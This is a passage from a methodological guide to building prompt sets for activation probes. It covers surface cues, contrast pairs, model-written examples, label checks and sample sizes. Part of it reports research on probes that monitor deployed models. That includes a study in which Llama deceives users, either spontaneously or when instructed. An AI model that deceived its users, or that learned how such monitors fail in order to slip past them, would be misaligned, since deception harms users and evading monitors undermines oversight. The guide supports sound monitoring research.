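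Some of the 87% is legitimate, since people do express ambition partly through words about goals and success. But this set can't show how much the model represents beyond vocabulary. The layer-0 probe gets roughly 300 of the test split's 2,370 or so ambition texts wrong, and a builder could check how many of those the probes on later layers get right. A better test would add negatives that use the same vocabulary but don't meet the study's definition of ambition, which requires effort, skill or courage. One example is "Jake hoped a million followers would turn up without his doing anything".

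### Rewriting a passage or drawing a separate one

A builder can make a negative by rewriting a positive or by taking a text from elsewhere. *POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) uses both methods. The benchmark covers 17 concepts with 37,693 passages, mostly 300 to 500 tokens long. It compares ways of combining the activations of a passage's tokens, but its scores also provide some evidence about negatives.

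For seven concepts that depend on particular words, such as hedging ("perhaps", "may"), the negatives are the same passages with those words removed or replaced. The two versions differ in length by at most 25 tokens. For the other ten concepts, Agarwal drew the negatives independently. The table gives some scores for Llama-3.1-8B, using the average over all tokens.

| Concept | Positives | Negatives | AUROC |
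|---|---|---|---|
| Academic tone | Scientific abstracts | Reddit posts | 1.00 |
| Bureaucratic language | US bills | Yelp reviews | 1.00 |
| Positive sentiment | Positive film reviews | Negative film reviews from the same site | 0.88 |
| Frustration | Reviews, Reddit posts and news | The same passages, with the frustration softened or removed | 0.87 |
| Hedging | Abstracts, news and bills | The same passages, made more assertive | 0.42 |
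| Causation | Abstracts, news and bills | The same passages, without words like "because" | 0.41 |

The five hardest concepts all have rewritten negatives, and the six easiest all have independent ones. In five of those six, the positives and negatives come from different collections. A probe for academic tone could therefore score perfectly by detecting scientific content or Reddit text.

The sixth is planning, which has the highest average of all 17 at 0.96. Its two classes come from the same three sources, but Agarwal removed passages with planning keywords only from the negatives, so any passage containing one must be a positive. Abdelwahab and colleagues avoided this by dropping a pair if either text contained the forbidden word.

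Agarwal attributes the low scores to the models, arguing that they don't represent concepts like hedging in a usable form at the chosen layer. Agarwal reports that neither a more powerful probe nor a method that uses gradients to find the most relevant tokens did any better. But all these methods used the same passages, so the results don't show whether the concept or the set of negatives made the task hard. If a rewrite changes five tokens in a passage of 400, only about 1% of the tokens differ, and averaging nearly erases the change. Building the negatives for one concept both ways would help show which explanation is right. Rewritten negatives don't always bring the score down to chance, as the results for the frustration concept show.

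The scores for hedging and causation are also too low to be chance. With 700 texts in each class, guessing gives an AUROC of 0.50 with a standard error of about 0.015, so 0.41 is six standard errors below chance. The likely cause is how the texts were split. Agarwal used five-fold cross-validation, which trains a probe on four fifths of the texts, tests it on the rest, and repeats this until every text has been tested. If the split ignores the pairs, the other member of a test passage's pair is in the training data about 80% of the time, with nearly the same activation and the opposite label. A probe that has partly memorised the training passages then gives the test passage that opposite label. This would also explain why the more powerful probe did slightly worse on these concepts. Both members of a pair should always go on the same side of the split.

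### Checks that need no model, or hardly any

A surface cue is a word, length, format or source that predicts the label but isn't the concept being probed. Researchers can check for such cues with three baselines that take little compute, each of which should use the same data split as the main probe.

The builder trains a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only word counts, and compares its AUROC with the probe's. Noël's scoring texts, with their AUROC of 0.993, would have failed this check. The builder also reads the words with the largest weights, which often reveal a cue that nobody thought of. A high classifier score doesn't prove that the probe relies on vocabulary, but it means the prompt set can't rule this out.

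Token count can be used as a score to test whether length alone separates positives from negatives. For pairs, counting how often the positive is longer can also reveal a small, consistent difference that AUROC understates. Suppose lengths are spread evenly between 300 and 500 tokens, and each positive is exactly ten tokens longer than its negative. Length alone then has an AUROC of only 0.55 across the set, which is close to chance. But the positive is longer in every pair, so any effect of length on the activations contributes to the difference of means. Making negatives by deleting text from positives tends to produce this pattern.

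Averaging the layer-0 activations gives a result similar to word counts, but it also reflects the similarities the model learned between words, so it can catch a cue spread over many synonyms. The last token at layer 0 is useless as a check because most texts end in a full stop. Wang and colleagues made a steering version by subtracting the layer-0 activation of "treasury" from that of "bank" and using the result to push the model towards "bank". Across their 15 target words, this baseline scored 0.43 out of 2 on sentences that already suited the target, compared with 1.28 for the direction from the clue lists. The clue lists evidently added something beyond the identity of the two words.

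### Why shuffled labels miss surface cues

Many researchers also check that accuracy collapses when they shuffle the labels, but this tests the probe rather than the prompts.

Suppose a set has eight training texts, four envious and four not, and the word "sigh" appears in all four envious texts and none of the others. A probe that detects only "sigh" gets all eight right. If the labels are shuffled so that two of the texts with "sigh" and two of those without it count as envious, detecting "sigh" gets four out of eight, which is chance. The probe therefore passes the check, even though it doesn't detect envy. The check can detect a probe powerful enough to memorise each text, because that probe would still get all eight right after the shuffle.

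Shuffling the labels can do so only if the builder checks the right score. Abdelwahab and colleagues shuffled the training labels but scored the probe on the original test labels. Random training labels carry no information about the real ones, so any probe should score about 50% on this test, even one that has memorised all its training texts. Their drop to 50% is therefore little evidence about either problem.

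In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed a version that carries over to new sentences. They studied probes that read each word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "walk" might be tagged as an adverb everywhere. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can score well only by recognising words and memorising their tags. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

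| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear one on real tags, but it is also much better at memorising, so its lead is no reason to prefer it.

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) reduces the method to two steps, assigning a random label to each word in the vocabulary and then labelling the corpus accordingly. To apply it to the eighty nouns in ten frames, the builder gives each noun a random label, trains the probe on seven frames and tests it on the other three. A linear probe will probably predict the random labels very well, because eighty nouns are few compared with the 4,096 numbers in each activation. A high score for "concrete"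 on the same nouns could therefore come from the probe memorising which nouns are concrete, so the real test has to use nouns that the probe has never seen.

Researchers disagree about what accuracy on random tags measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table can solve the task without learning any parameters, by returning the tag a word had in training, or the most common tag if the word is new. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the activations came from a random model instead of a trained one. So this accuracy depends on how easily a probe can read a word's identity from the activations, as well as on the probe's power. That fits Hewitt and Liang's finding that ELMo's first layer beat its second on real tags (97.2% vs. 96.6%) but had lower selectivity (26.0 vs. 31.4), perhaps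 because word identity is easier to read from the first layer. Selectivity is therefore safest for comparing probes on the same activations.

Shrinking the probe, like shuffling, doesn't rule out reliance on surface cues. Abdelwahab and colleagues compressed the activations from 4,096 numbers to 40 and still detected ambition with at least 75% accuracy in the three layers they tried. A probe with 40 weights can't memorise thousands of texts, but a single weight is enough to detect a word such as "sigh".

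### Breaking the link between cue and label

When a baseline scores too well, the builder can add texts that contain the surface cue or the concept, but not both. The word "urgent" is a likely cue for high-stakes messages.

| | High-stakes | Low-stakes |
|---|---|---|
| With "urgent" | Urgent: my father has chest pain. | Urgent: I need a name for my goldfish. |
| Without "urgent" | Delete all the backups from before Friday. | What rhymes with "purple"? |

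If a set of 100 texts has 40 positives with the cue word, 40 negatives without it, 10 positives without it and 10 negatives with it, the word alone predicts the label 80% of the time. With 25 of each kind, the word predicts the label no better than chance. Positives without the word matter as much as negatives with it, but people building prompt sets are more likely to forget the positives.

This works only for cues the builder has noticed, so the builder needs to rerun the word counts after each repair. It also discards information a monitor could use. In real traffic, people may well write "urgent" more often when something serious is happening, and a probe trained on the balanced set will not use that correlation.

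### What pairing costs

Contrast pairs differ in the concept and as little else as possible, so they control for many cues at once, including ones nobody has noticed. Their main drawback is that tight constraints produce odd writing. GPT-4o produced "A proposal was eventually sent out, amidst cheers and congratulations" from a template in which someone throws out a key "amid prayers and imprecations". Few people write like that, and a direction found in such prose may not work as well on ordinary messages. The clue lists are even less like ordinary text.

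Rewriting only one class of prompts can also leave traces that distinguish it from the other. If a script deletes "because" from the negatives, some of them will read like run-on sentences, and a probe may learn to detect edited text. Rewriting the positives too, in ways that preserve the concept, helps prevent this. Model-written text can also contain artefacts, so both classes need to be produced in the same way.

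Tight matching also discards a lot of material. Wang and colleagues started with 500 pairs of clue lists for each pair of words and kept about 130. They dropped lists for faults such as giving away the answer, using near-synonyms or differing in length by more than two tokens. They also removed material that a probe could not separate with an AUROC of at least 0.70. This filter is sensible for building a steering vector, but in a study of whether a model distinguishes guilt from shame, it would remove the evidence that the model doesn't.

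Builders can't write matched pairs for some concepts. They can easily remove a few hedges from a passage, but academic tone runs through every sentence, so removing it produces a different text. For such concepts, they can draw separate positives and negatives from the same source and match them on topic and length, as with the film reviews. Even when pairs are possible, seven hundred of them cover only seven hundred subjects, so it makes sense to find the direction with pairs and then test it on unpaired, unedited texts.

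## Having a language model write the examples

Few people would write seven hundred matched pairs by hand, so researchers usually have a language model write them. Checkervarty (2026) says in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* that nearly all the training data for probes that monitor deployed models is model-written, because labelled conversations are scarcest for the concepts people most want to monitor. A model can write fifty high-stakes messages in minutes, far faster than anyone could find them in real traffic. It can also write the same scene twice, once with the concept and once without. Model-written text is also cheap. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) paid $180 for 20,000 stories by four models, totalling 12.8 million words.

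The drawback is that the examples are a sample of what the generator (the model that writes them) tends to write, which can be quite unlike the texts the conclusion is about.

### Repeated names, plots and phrases

Hamilton and Mimno used five bare requests, such as "Write a story", with small models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. At least one of eleven words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Half had a lighthouse, and 26.5% mentioned an Elias, a name about 900 times as common in the stories as in contemporary English novels. Hamilton and Mimno saw similar behaviour with more complex requests, which are closer to what someone building a prompt set would write.

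The harm depends on whether the habit is the same in both classes. If the name Elias appears equally often in stories with and without envy, a probe can't use it to predict the label, although the set still covers fewer people and places than its size suggests. If the name appears mostly in the envious stories, it becomes a surface cue. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, found that their generator tended to use the name Maya in stories about joy and Marcus in stories about anger. A probe trained on such stories could separate joy from anger by the name alone.

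Switching generators has limited benefit because models share many habits. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested 25 models on the same open-ended requests and found that the most similar answers often came from different models. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) think this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the study compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to differ more. The study's best-known example, metaphors about time, was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Even so, 80.5% of the 750 time metaphors they collected from fifteen models compared time to a river.

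A study's result can also depend on which model writes the examples. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) had two small models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write nine stories for each of 171 emotions. They computed a direction for every emotion in each model from each set of stories, then checked whether the main differences between the directions matched people's ratings of the emotions. The correlation with ratings of pleasantness was strong for every combination of model and stories, at 0.72 to 0.83 in the best layer. The correlation with arousal, which is high for rage and low for calm, reached 0.45 and 0.41 with Gemma's stories but only 0.17 and 0.21 with Apertus's.

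Both models showed this gap, so it probably comes from the stories rather than from either model processing its own prose more easily. Researchers who had only the Apertus stories could easily have concluded that small models barely represent arousal.

### Labels that do not hold

A generator doesn't always write what the request asks for, and agreement among several models is a weaker check than it sounds. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) studied how a concept's direction changes from layer to layer, using pairs of paragraphs for 17 concepts such as negation, sarcasm and deception. The paper dates from May, and an August revision withdrew several of its claims. Fourteen models from five companies wrote the pairs, 250 for nearly every concept. Both paragraphs in a pair cover the same topic, but only one contains the concept. The study kept a pair only if all the models that had contributed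 to it agreed on the labels.

Thirty-one people then rated 180 of the pairs and found only 119 (66%) clean. Moral valence was the worst concept, with no clean pairs among the ten reviewed. Its negatives were morally bad when they should have been neutral. Henry describes this concept as "Ethical evaluation (positive/negative)", so the generators may all have followed the wrong reading. Causation and deception had a milder form of the same problem. Ten pairs is a small sample, but if a quarter of the moral valence pairs were clean, a random ten would include no clean pairs only about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰).

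A probe's accuracy would not have revealed this, because good and bad deeds are easy to tell apart. A companion paper, *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), warns that probes separate pairs of opposites perfectly, so only human raters can catch such pairs.

The pairs for exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data, had a cruder fault. About 72% of them had their labels the wrong way round. If a share f of the pairs is inverted and those pairs are otherwise like the rest, the difference of means becomes

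(1 − f)d − fd = (1 − 2f)d

With f = 0.72, this is −0.44d, which points the wrong way and is less than half as long as it should be. Henry's cosines don't depend on the sign of a direction, so even a complete inversion would have left them unchanged. Henry would almost certainly have found the mistake by reading twenty pairs. He corrected the labels, which left 249 pairs, and reran the analysis.

Leaving out any one generator did not change the results. But all fourteen generators are language models, and they may share a way of writing contrasts that people don't. Henry specifies a test for this but has not run it. The test would repeat the analysis with pairs written by people and a control set in a matching style.

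### Behaviour described instead of performed

A model-written text can be a good example of envy, because envy can be a property of a text. Deceiving a user, however, is something a model does. If a generator writes a conversation in which an assistant lies, the model under study only receives the lie as input. Researchers can get closer to an example of the model itself deceiving a user by telling it to lie, but then it is also following an instruction.

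In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared the two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. GPT-5 mini wrote scenarios that each contained a fact and a question about it, and Llama wrote all the answers. In one set, the prompt told Llama to answer honestly or deceptively. In the other, the prompt only gave Llama a reason to deceive, and another model judged whether Llama had deceived.

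| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | Instructed deception | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous deception | Instructed deception | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous deception | Spontaneous deception | 0.981 |
| Instructed deception | Spontaneous deception | 0.918 |

The last figure is respectable, although it comes from the best token position that Luikham tried. The difference is much larger for probes that also classify the type of deception. A probe trained on instructed deception and tested on spontaneous deception correctly classified 99.5% of honest answers but only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions. When the training and test sets were swapped, the probe correctly classified at least 92% of every type.

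Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can find them will also find the obvious ones. Another explanation is that the labels in the instructed set came from the instruction, which is part of the text that Llama reads. A probe can therefore score perfectly on that set by detecting an order to lie, which is absent from spontaneous deception.

For behaviours like this, it makes sense to let the generator write the situations and the model under study write the answers. However, the behaviour may be rare. Llama seldom fabricated anything without being told to, and Luikham dropped a third type of deception, distortion, because the scenarios produced too little of it.

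### Stretching a handful of real examples

If a few real examples exist, a model can write more like them. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested this on spam in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026, written for a NeurIPS 2025 workshop). They gave GPT-4o-mini one to ten real spam emails, asked for more, and trained probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9B.

Doubling the positives in this way raised AUROC by 0.026 on average for the five best probes. With the cut-off set to wrongly flag 1% of legitimate mail, the share of spam they caught rose by ten percentage points. Doubling the number of real spam emails would have helped about as much. Performance fell at ten and twenty times the original number, especially when there were very few real emails to start from.

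Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes began to learn GPT-4o-mini's style. This is likely, because only the positives were model-written. If the set has u times as many positives as there are real ones, the average positive activation is

μ₁ = (1/u) × real average + (1 − 1/u) × model-written average

When emails from GPT-4o-mini double the number of positive examples, they contribute half of the positive class's average, and at twenty times the original number, they contribute 95%. The negatives are all real emails, so the difference between the two class averages increasingly separates a model's prose from people's. Probes that compare a text with these averages performed much worse with the extra emails. Probes on sparse autoencoder features kept improving even at twenty times the original number, so the damage depends on the type of probe.

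The request was for emails that were "completely unique and diverse in structure", and a script rejected exact duplicates. When Tyagi and Heimersheim read the emails, they found that some were still very similar.

Using more real negatives may be more worthwhile than having a language model write examples. With one to ten real positives, training on 1,750 negatives rather than one negative per positive raised AUROC by 0.045. On spam sent by text message, AUROC rose by only 0.012, and the share of spam caught fell by three percentage points.

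### A worked request

Many of these problems are easier to prevent in the request than to fix afterwards. The request below asks for one pair for "high-stakes". The parts in brackets change with each request.

> A message is high-stakes if acting on a wrong reply to it could seriously injure someone, lose a large sum of money or permanently destroy data.
>
> Kind: [an instruction to an AI agent that can use company systems]
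>
> Scenario: [moving customer records to a new server]
>
> Sender: [Oksana, who works in accounts]
>
> Write two messages that this sender might type in this scenario. One is high-stakes. The other is about the same records and sounds just as pressing, but is not high-stakes. Make both 30 to 60 words long. Do not use "urgent", "risk" or "critical" in either. Do not begin with any of these openings: [the last 25 openings].

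Naming the kind has the best evidence. Checkervarty found that it raised AUROC by 0.14 to 0.18 with three of four generators for probes that detect whether a reply follows the user's instruction, though the gains for other concepts were smaller. The builder should save the kind with each text. Checkervarty's texts weren't labeled by kind, so a model had to sort them afterwards, and one of the six kinds ended up with one to eight positives per set. That kind was about exaggerated answers, and its positives were plain answers about a text, which look much like the positives of other kinds.

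The scenario and the sender come from fixed lists. Cheng and Kriegeskorte wrote 15 scenarios for each of eight topics and listed 100 names. They stepped through the names at a fixed interval that has no common factor with 100 other than 1, so every name was used before any was repeated. As a result, no name occurred more than four times with the same emotion.

A high-stakes set with four kinds and fifteen scenarios for each, 60 in total, could work the same way. Pair number i uses scenario i mod 60 and name 37i mod 100, where "mod" means the remainder after division. The lowest common multiple of 60 and 100 is 300, so the first 300 pairs all have different combinations. Both messages in a pair share the same name and scenario, so neither the name nor the scenario can reveal the label.

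Pools vary only what is on the list, so other features of the stories can still repeat. Four of the sixteen stories that Cheng and Kriegeskorte print begin with someone who "sat across from" someone else (a manager, a doctor, a loan officer and a best friend). The list itself can also be repetitive. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) gives 100 topics for seeding emotion stories, and in many of them someone discovers something, such as a hidden room or their teenage diary on the internet. The case for pools is based on how generators behave without them, not on a measured improvement in any probe.

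In Checkervarty's experiments, mixing several generators helped for high-stakes conversations, made no difference for harmful replies and hurt for instruction-following. A second generator is still useful as a check. If each generator writes both classes, the builder can compute a direction from each one's texts and compare the results. Van der Ben and colleagues discovered the problem with arousal this way.

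### Checking what comes back

Near-duplicates should be removed first, since every later check takes time. The usual method is to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and to drop one of any two texts whose embeddings have a cosine above some cut-off. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of the pairs had a cosine above 0.8. A cut-off of 0.8 would therefore remove many texts that only share a subject, so it is better to read some examples near the cut-off before fixing it. The two halves of a contrast pair are similar on purpose and have to be kept or removed together.

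Removing near-duplicates may not improve the probe. Checkervarty found that filtering generated sets by wording or by shape had no effect, although neither filter is quite the same as removing near-duplicates. The main reasons to remove them are to get an accurate count of distinct examples and to avoid having copies of the same example in both the training and test data.

The next step is blind relabelling, in which a model or a person applies the written definition to each text without seeing the requested label or the other half of the pair. Showing one text at a time matters because a rater who has to pick the half with more moral valence may well choose the good deed over the bad one, without noticing that the bad deed also expresses a moral evaluation. The rater will recognize that it does when shown the bad deed alone and asked whether it expresses one.

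A model can relabel the whole set, but people need to check a sample, and they won't agree perfectly either. The four people who labelled ambition and envy for Abdelwahab and colleagues had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.75, meaning their agreement was three quarters of the way from chance to perfect. If half the texts have the concept, chance agreement is 50%, so any two of them agreed on about 87.5% of the texts. Luikham's model judge came close to that, agreeing with a person on 85% of 120 answers for fabrication and 82% for omission. There is good evidence that blind relabelling finds bad labels, but none of these studies measured how much it improves a probe.

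The last precaution is to hold back a set of texts that people wrote and use it only for testing, because probes can score much higher on model-written texts. In Checkervarty's results, probes trained on generated high-stakes conversations of one kind had a median AUROC of 0.98 on generated conversations of other kinds, but only 0.80 on conversations from existing datasets.

More generated text doesn't necessarily close such a gap. Probes trained on conversations from the existing datasets levelled off at a median AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, depending on the concept, when tested on the same kind of conversation. Probes trained on generated conversations of that kind levelled off at 0.84 to 0.96. Having a model read some of the real conversations and write the generation requests from them raised that level by up to 0.23. Real texts used this way have to stay out of the test set.

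## How many examples, and of how many kinds

Text is so easy to generate that a prompt set can be almost any size. Testing a probe often requires more texts than training it.

### What twenty prompts cannot show

The first Gemma study used ten abstract and ten concrete prompts. If its researcher had trained a linear probe on them, the probe could have separated the two groups perfectly, even if the labels had been random.

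This follows from a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965. There are eight ways to label three points on a sheet of paper "present" or "absent", and if the points don't all lie on one line, a straight line can separate the labels in all eight. With four points, a line can separate at most 14 of the 16 labellings. In d dimensions, the equivalent of the line is a hyperplane, which can separate every labelling of up to d + 1 points, provided they are in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points on a line or four on a plane.

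Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the full count by adding one point at a time. Sometimes the hyperplane that separates the old points can also pass exactly through the new one. A tiny shift then puts the new point on either side, so one labelling becomes two. Otherwise the new point can have only one label, and the count stays the same. Passing through a given point uses up one dimension, so the number of labellings that double is the count for one dimension fewer. For a probe with an offset, the number of labellings of p points that it can separate is

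2 × [C(p−1, 0) + C(p−1, 1) + ... + C(p−1, d)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For four points on paper, this is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. When p is d + 1 or less, the formula gives 2ᵖ, which is every possible labelling. When p is 2(d + 1), it gives exactly half of them.

Each activation in Gemma 3 270M has 640 numbers, according to a configuration file on Hugging Face. If the activations are in general position, a linear probe on this model can therefore fit any labelling of up to 641 texts, and half of all labellings of 1,282 texts. Real activations don't always meet this condition. For example, texts that end in the same token have identical last-token activations at layer 0. But the activations of twenty different prompts will almost certainly meet the condition at a middle layer.

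A score on held-out texts is more informative, but twenty texts give only a rough one. Suppose a probe labels 18 of 20 correctly. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way:

0.90 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 20) = 0.90 ± 0.13

This runs from 77% to 103%, and no probe can get 103% right. The Wilson interval, from 1927, avoids the problem. If p is now the share correct, n the number of texts and z = 1.96, it is

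[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 18 out of 20, this is (0.996 ± 0.163)/1.192, or 70% to 97%. The probe could be mediocre or excellent.

| Correct | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 77% to 103% | 70% to 97% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 180 of 200 | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the usual 95% confidence interval on simulated results with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals also performed badly. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which were reliable even in small samples.

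The Wilson formula applies to the share of correct labels, but AUROC is just as noisy in small samples. With ten texts in each class, a probe that scores texts at random has an AUROC above 0.70 about 7% of the time. A researcher who tries every layer and reports the best one has many chances to get such a result.

### A hundred prompts that count as twenty-four

In its second round, the Gemma study put each of its twenty words into five frames, making a hundred prompts. If the result depends mostly on the word, these prompts provide much less evidence than a hundred separate words would, because a probe that gets "bridge" wrong in one frame will probably get it wrong in the others.

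Survey statisticians measure this loss with Leslie Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, applies to language models:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1)

Here n̄ is the number of prompts per word and ρ is the correlation between results for the same word. Dividing the total number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative.

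Suppose ρ is 0.8 and the probe is right 90% of the time overall. If it gets a word wrong in one frame, it then has an 82% chance of getting the same word wrong in another. The design effect is 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2, so the hundred prompts give about as much information as 100/4.2, or about 24, independent prompts. Using fifty frames would make a thousand prompts, but they would be equivalent to only about 25 independent ones. Varying the frames is still necessary for finding out how much the wording matters, but it can't replace adding more words.

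If the probe gets 90 of the 100 prompts right, the Wilson interval is 83% to 94% when all 100 are treated as independent. Using the effective sample size of 23.8 instead gives 72% to 97%, only slightly narrower than the interval for twenty words in one frame.

Real test sets show the same effect. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examined a set of 2,500 school maths questions, made up of 250 questions, each in ten languages. The standard error of a model's score was 0.86 percentage points when all 2,500 were treated as independent, and 1.62 after allowing for the translations. The design effect is therefore (1.62/0.86)², or about 3.5, so the 2,500 questions give about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

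The correction Miller used, clustered standard errors, needs many groups. *GYROval* cites a standard minimum of about fifty, below which the standard errors come out too small. With only twenty words, it is simpler to average each word's results over its frames and treat the twenty averages as the data. This still assumes that the words are independent, but ten words about public issues may well succeed or fail together, and would then provide less evidence than ten independent words.

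### Learning curves for three concepts

A probe does not necessarily need thousands of training examples. It can fit eighty texts whatever their labels, but it may still learn something from them that holds for new texts. The most direct evidence on how many examples a probe needs comes from Checkervarty's October 2026 study, which held the method fixed and varied the concept.

The three concepts were high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Checkervarty tested the probes on 6,462 conversations in fourteen test sets, each with its own kind of text. Four sets, from McKenzie and colleagues, covered high-stakes situations, four covered harmful replies, and six covered instruction-following. Each of those six had its own type of failure, such as refusing a harmless question, contradicting a document that the user supplied, or answering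 the previous question again. Nearly all the tests for harmful replies and instruction-following paired the same user message with a good and a bad reply, so the topic couldn't reveal the label.

Four language models wrote the training conversations, 600 per concept for each of two requests. The general request gave a definition and one example. The detailed request also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets. Checkervarty then trained probes on 10 to 590 of these conversations, half of them positive, with eight random draws at each size. The main probe used layer 32 of Gemma-3-27B-IT. It scored every token and took a weighted average of the scores.

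The table gives the average AUROC over the four generators with the detailed request.

| Training texts | High-stakes | Harmful replies | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 80 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 170 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 590 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

Cutting the set from 590 texts to 80 lowered probe performance by at most 0.024 for high-stakes and 0.055 for harmful replies, whichever model wrote the texts, but by 0.076 to 0.208 for instruction-following. With real training conversations, using 80 instead of the largest number tested again lowered performance most for instruction-following, by 0.18, compared with 0.06 for high-stakes and 0.02 for harmful replies. The same probe design reached about 0.98 on all three concepts when Checkervarty trained it on the test distributions themselves, so instruction-following isn't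 simply too hard for it.

To compare the curves, Checkervarty fitted each one with the formula

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (m/n)ᵏ)

where A(n) is the AUROC after n training texts, L is where the curve starts, U is the level it approaches and k is its steepness. The remaining number, m, is the half-gain size. When n equals m, the fraction is one half, so the probe has made half of its eventual improvement. For example, a probe that starts at 0.50, approaches 0.94 and has a half-gain size of 20 reaches 0.72 with twenty texts.

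The median half-gain size was 22 texts for high-stakes, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction-following. Differences between the test sets, mostly between concepts, explained 42% to 45% of the variance in the logarithm of the half-gain size. The choice of generator, probed model and request together explained less than 10%. Within instruction-following, however, the choice of generator explained about as much as the differences between test sets.

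The individual estimates are rough. For a third of the curves that rose at all, the 95% interval for the half-gain size spanned more than a factor of ten. The difference between 22 and 164 is much more reliable than either number.

### Why instruction-following needs more

The number of kinds of text probably explains only part of the difference between 164 and 22. Instruction-following has six kinds and the other concepts have four, which is one and a half times as many, while 164 is more than seven times 22.

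To find the reason, Checkervarty made three versions of a training set for each target kind: one with only texts of that kind, one with texts of every kind, and one with every kind except the target. It trained probes on each version and tested them all on the same texts of the target kind. Three measures summarise the results.

- R is the half-gain size of the mixed set divided by that of the target kind alone. If texts of other kinds are just as useful, R is 1. If they are useless, only one text in K helps in an even mixture of K kinds, so R is K.
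- G is the improvement from the set without the target kind, as a share of the improvement from the full mixture. A value of 1 means that the other kinds can do the whole job.
- T is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and scored on the other kinds in the same collection. It needs neither learning curves nor a separate test set.

Checkervarty did this with the generated conversations and again with real ones. The table gives the medians.

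| Concept | Training texts | Half-gain size, own kind | Half-gain size, mixed | R | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | Generated | 7 | 8 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| High-stakes | Real | 12 | 16 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | Generated | 7 | 18 | 2.1 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Harmful replies | Real | 9 | 20 | 2.5 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Instruction-following | Generated | 11 | 117 | 5.3 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
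| Instruction-following | Real | 17 | 75 | 4.7 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

(The mixed figures differ from 22, 22 and 164 because they come from a smaller set of curves.)

Each of the three concepts needs 7 to 11 generated texts or 9 to 17 real ones, if the texts are of the right kind. The concepts differ in how much texts of other kinds help. A probe trained on medical notes and tool calls has learned most of what it needs to detect high stakes in chatbot conversations. For instruction-following, a mixed set of real conversations had to be almost five times as large as a set of the right kind.

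A probe trained on one kind of failure to follow instructions can transfer badly to another, since a refusal usually contains a phrase like "I can't help with that", which doesn't appear in an answer that contradicts a document. On real conversations, a probe trained on refusals was near chance on every other kind of failure, but training on the other kinds gave 85% of the improvement on refusals. A single average can hide such differences, so a builder should check transfer in both directions.

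On generated text, the half-gain size for instruction-following was about ten times that of the other concepts when the sets were mixed, but only 1.6 times when the texts were of the right kind. Poor transfer therefore accounts for 79% of the gap on a logarithmic scale, compared with 66% for real text. Another of Checkervarty's experiments supports this explanation. When the request described only one kind of failure and the test covered only that kind, the median half-gain size for instruction-following fell from about 100 to 38.

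Checkervarty computed a difference-of-means direction for each kind of example. These directions were about as close to perpendicular for high-stakes as for instruction-following, so the angles between them would not have revealed the difference between the two concepts. Yet the direction from one high-stakes kind separated positive from negative examples in the other kinds with an AUROC of 0.95.

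This is possible because a probe trained on one kind can separate the classes of another even when the cosine between their directions is small. Suppose the directions for two kinds each have a length of 10 and a cosine of 0.2, which is an angle of 78 degrees. Along the first direction, the two classes of the second kind are 0.2 × 10 = 2 units apart. If the texts in each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 along that direction, the AUROC is 0.92. To find out whether one kind can stand in for another, a builder should therefore train a probe on the first and score it on the second rather than measure the angle.

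### Predicting the size from transfer

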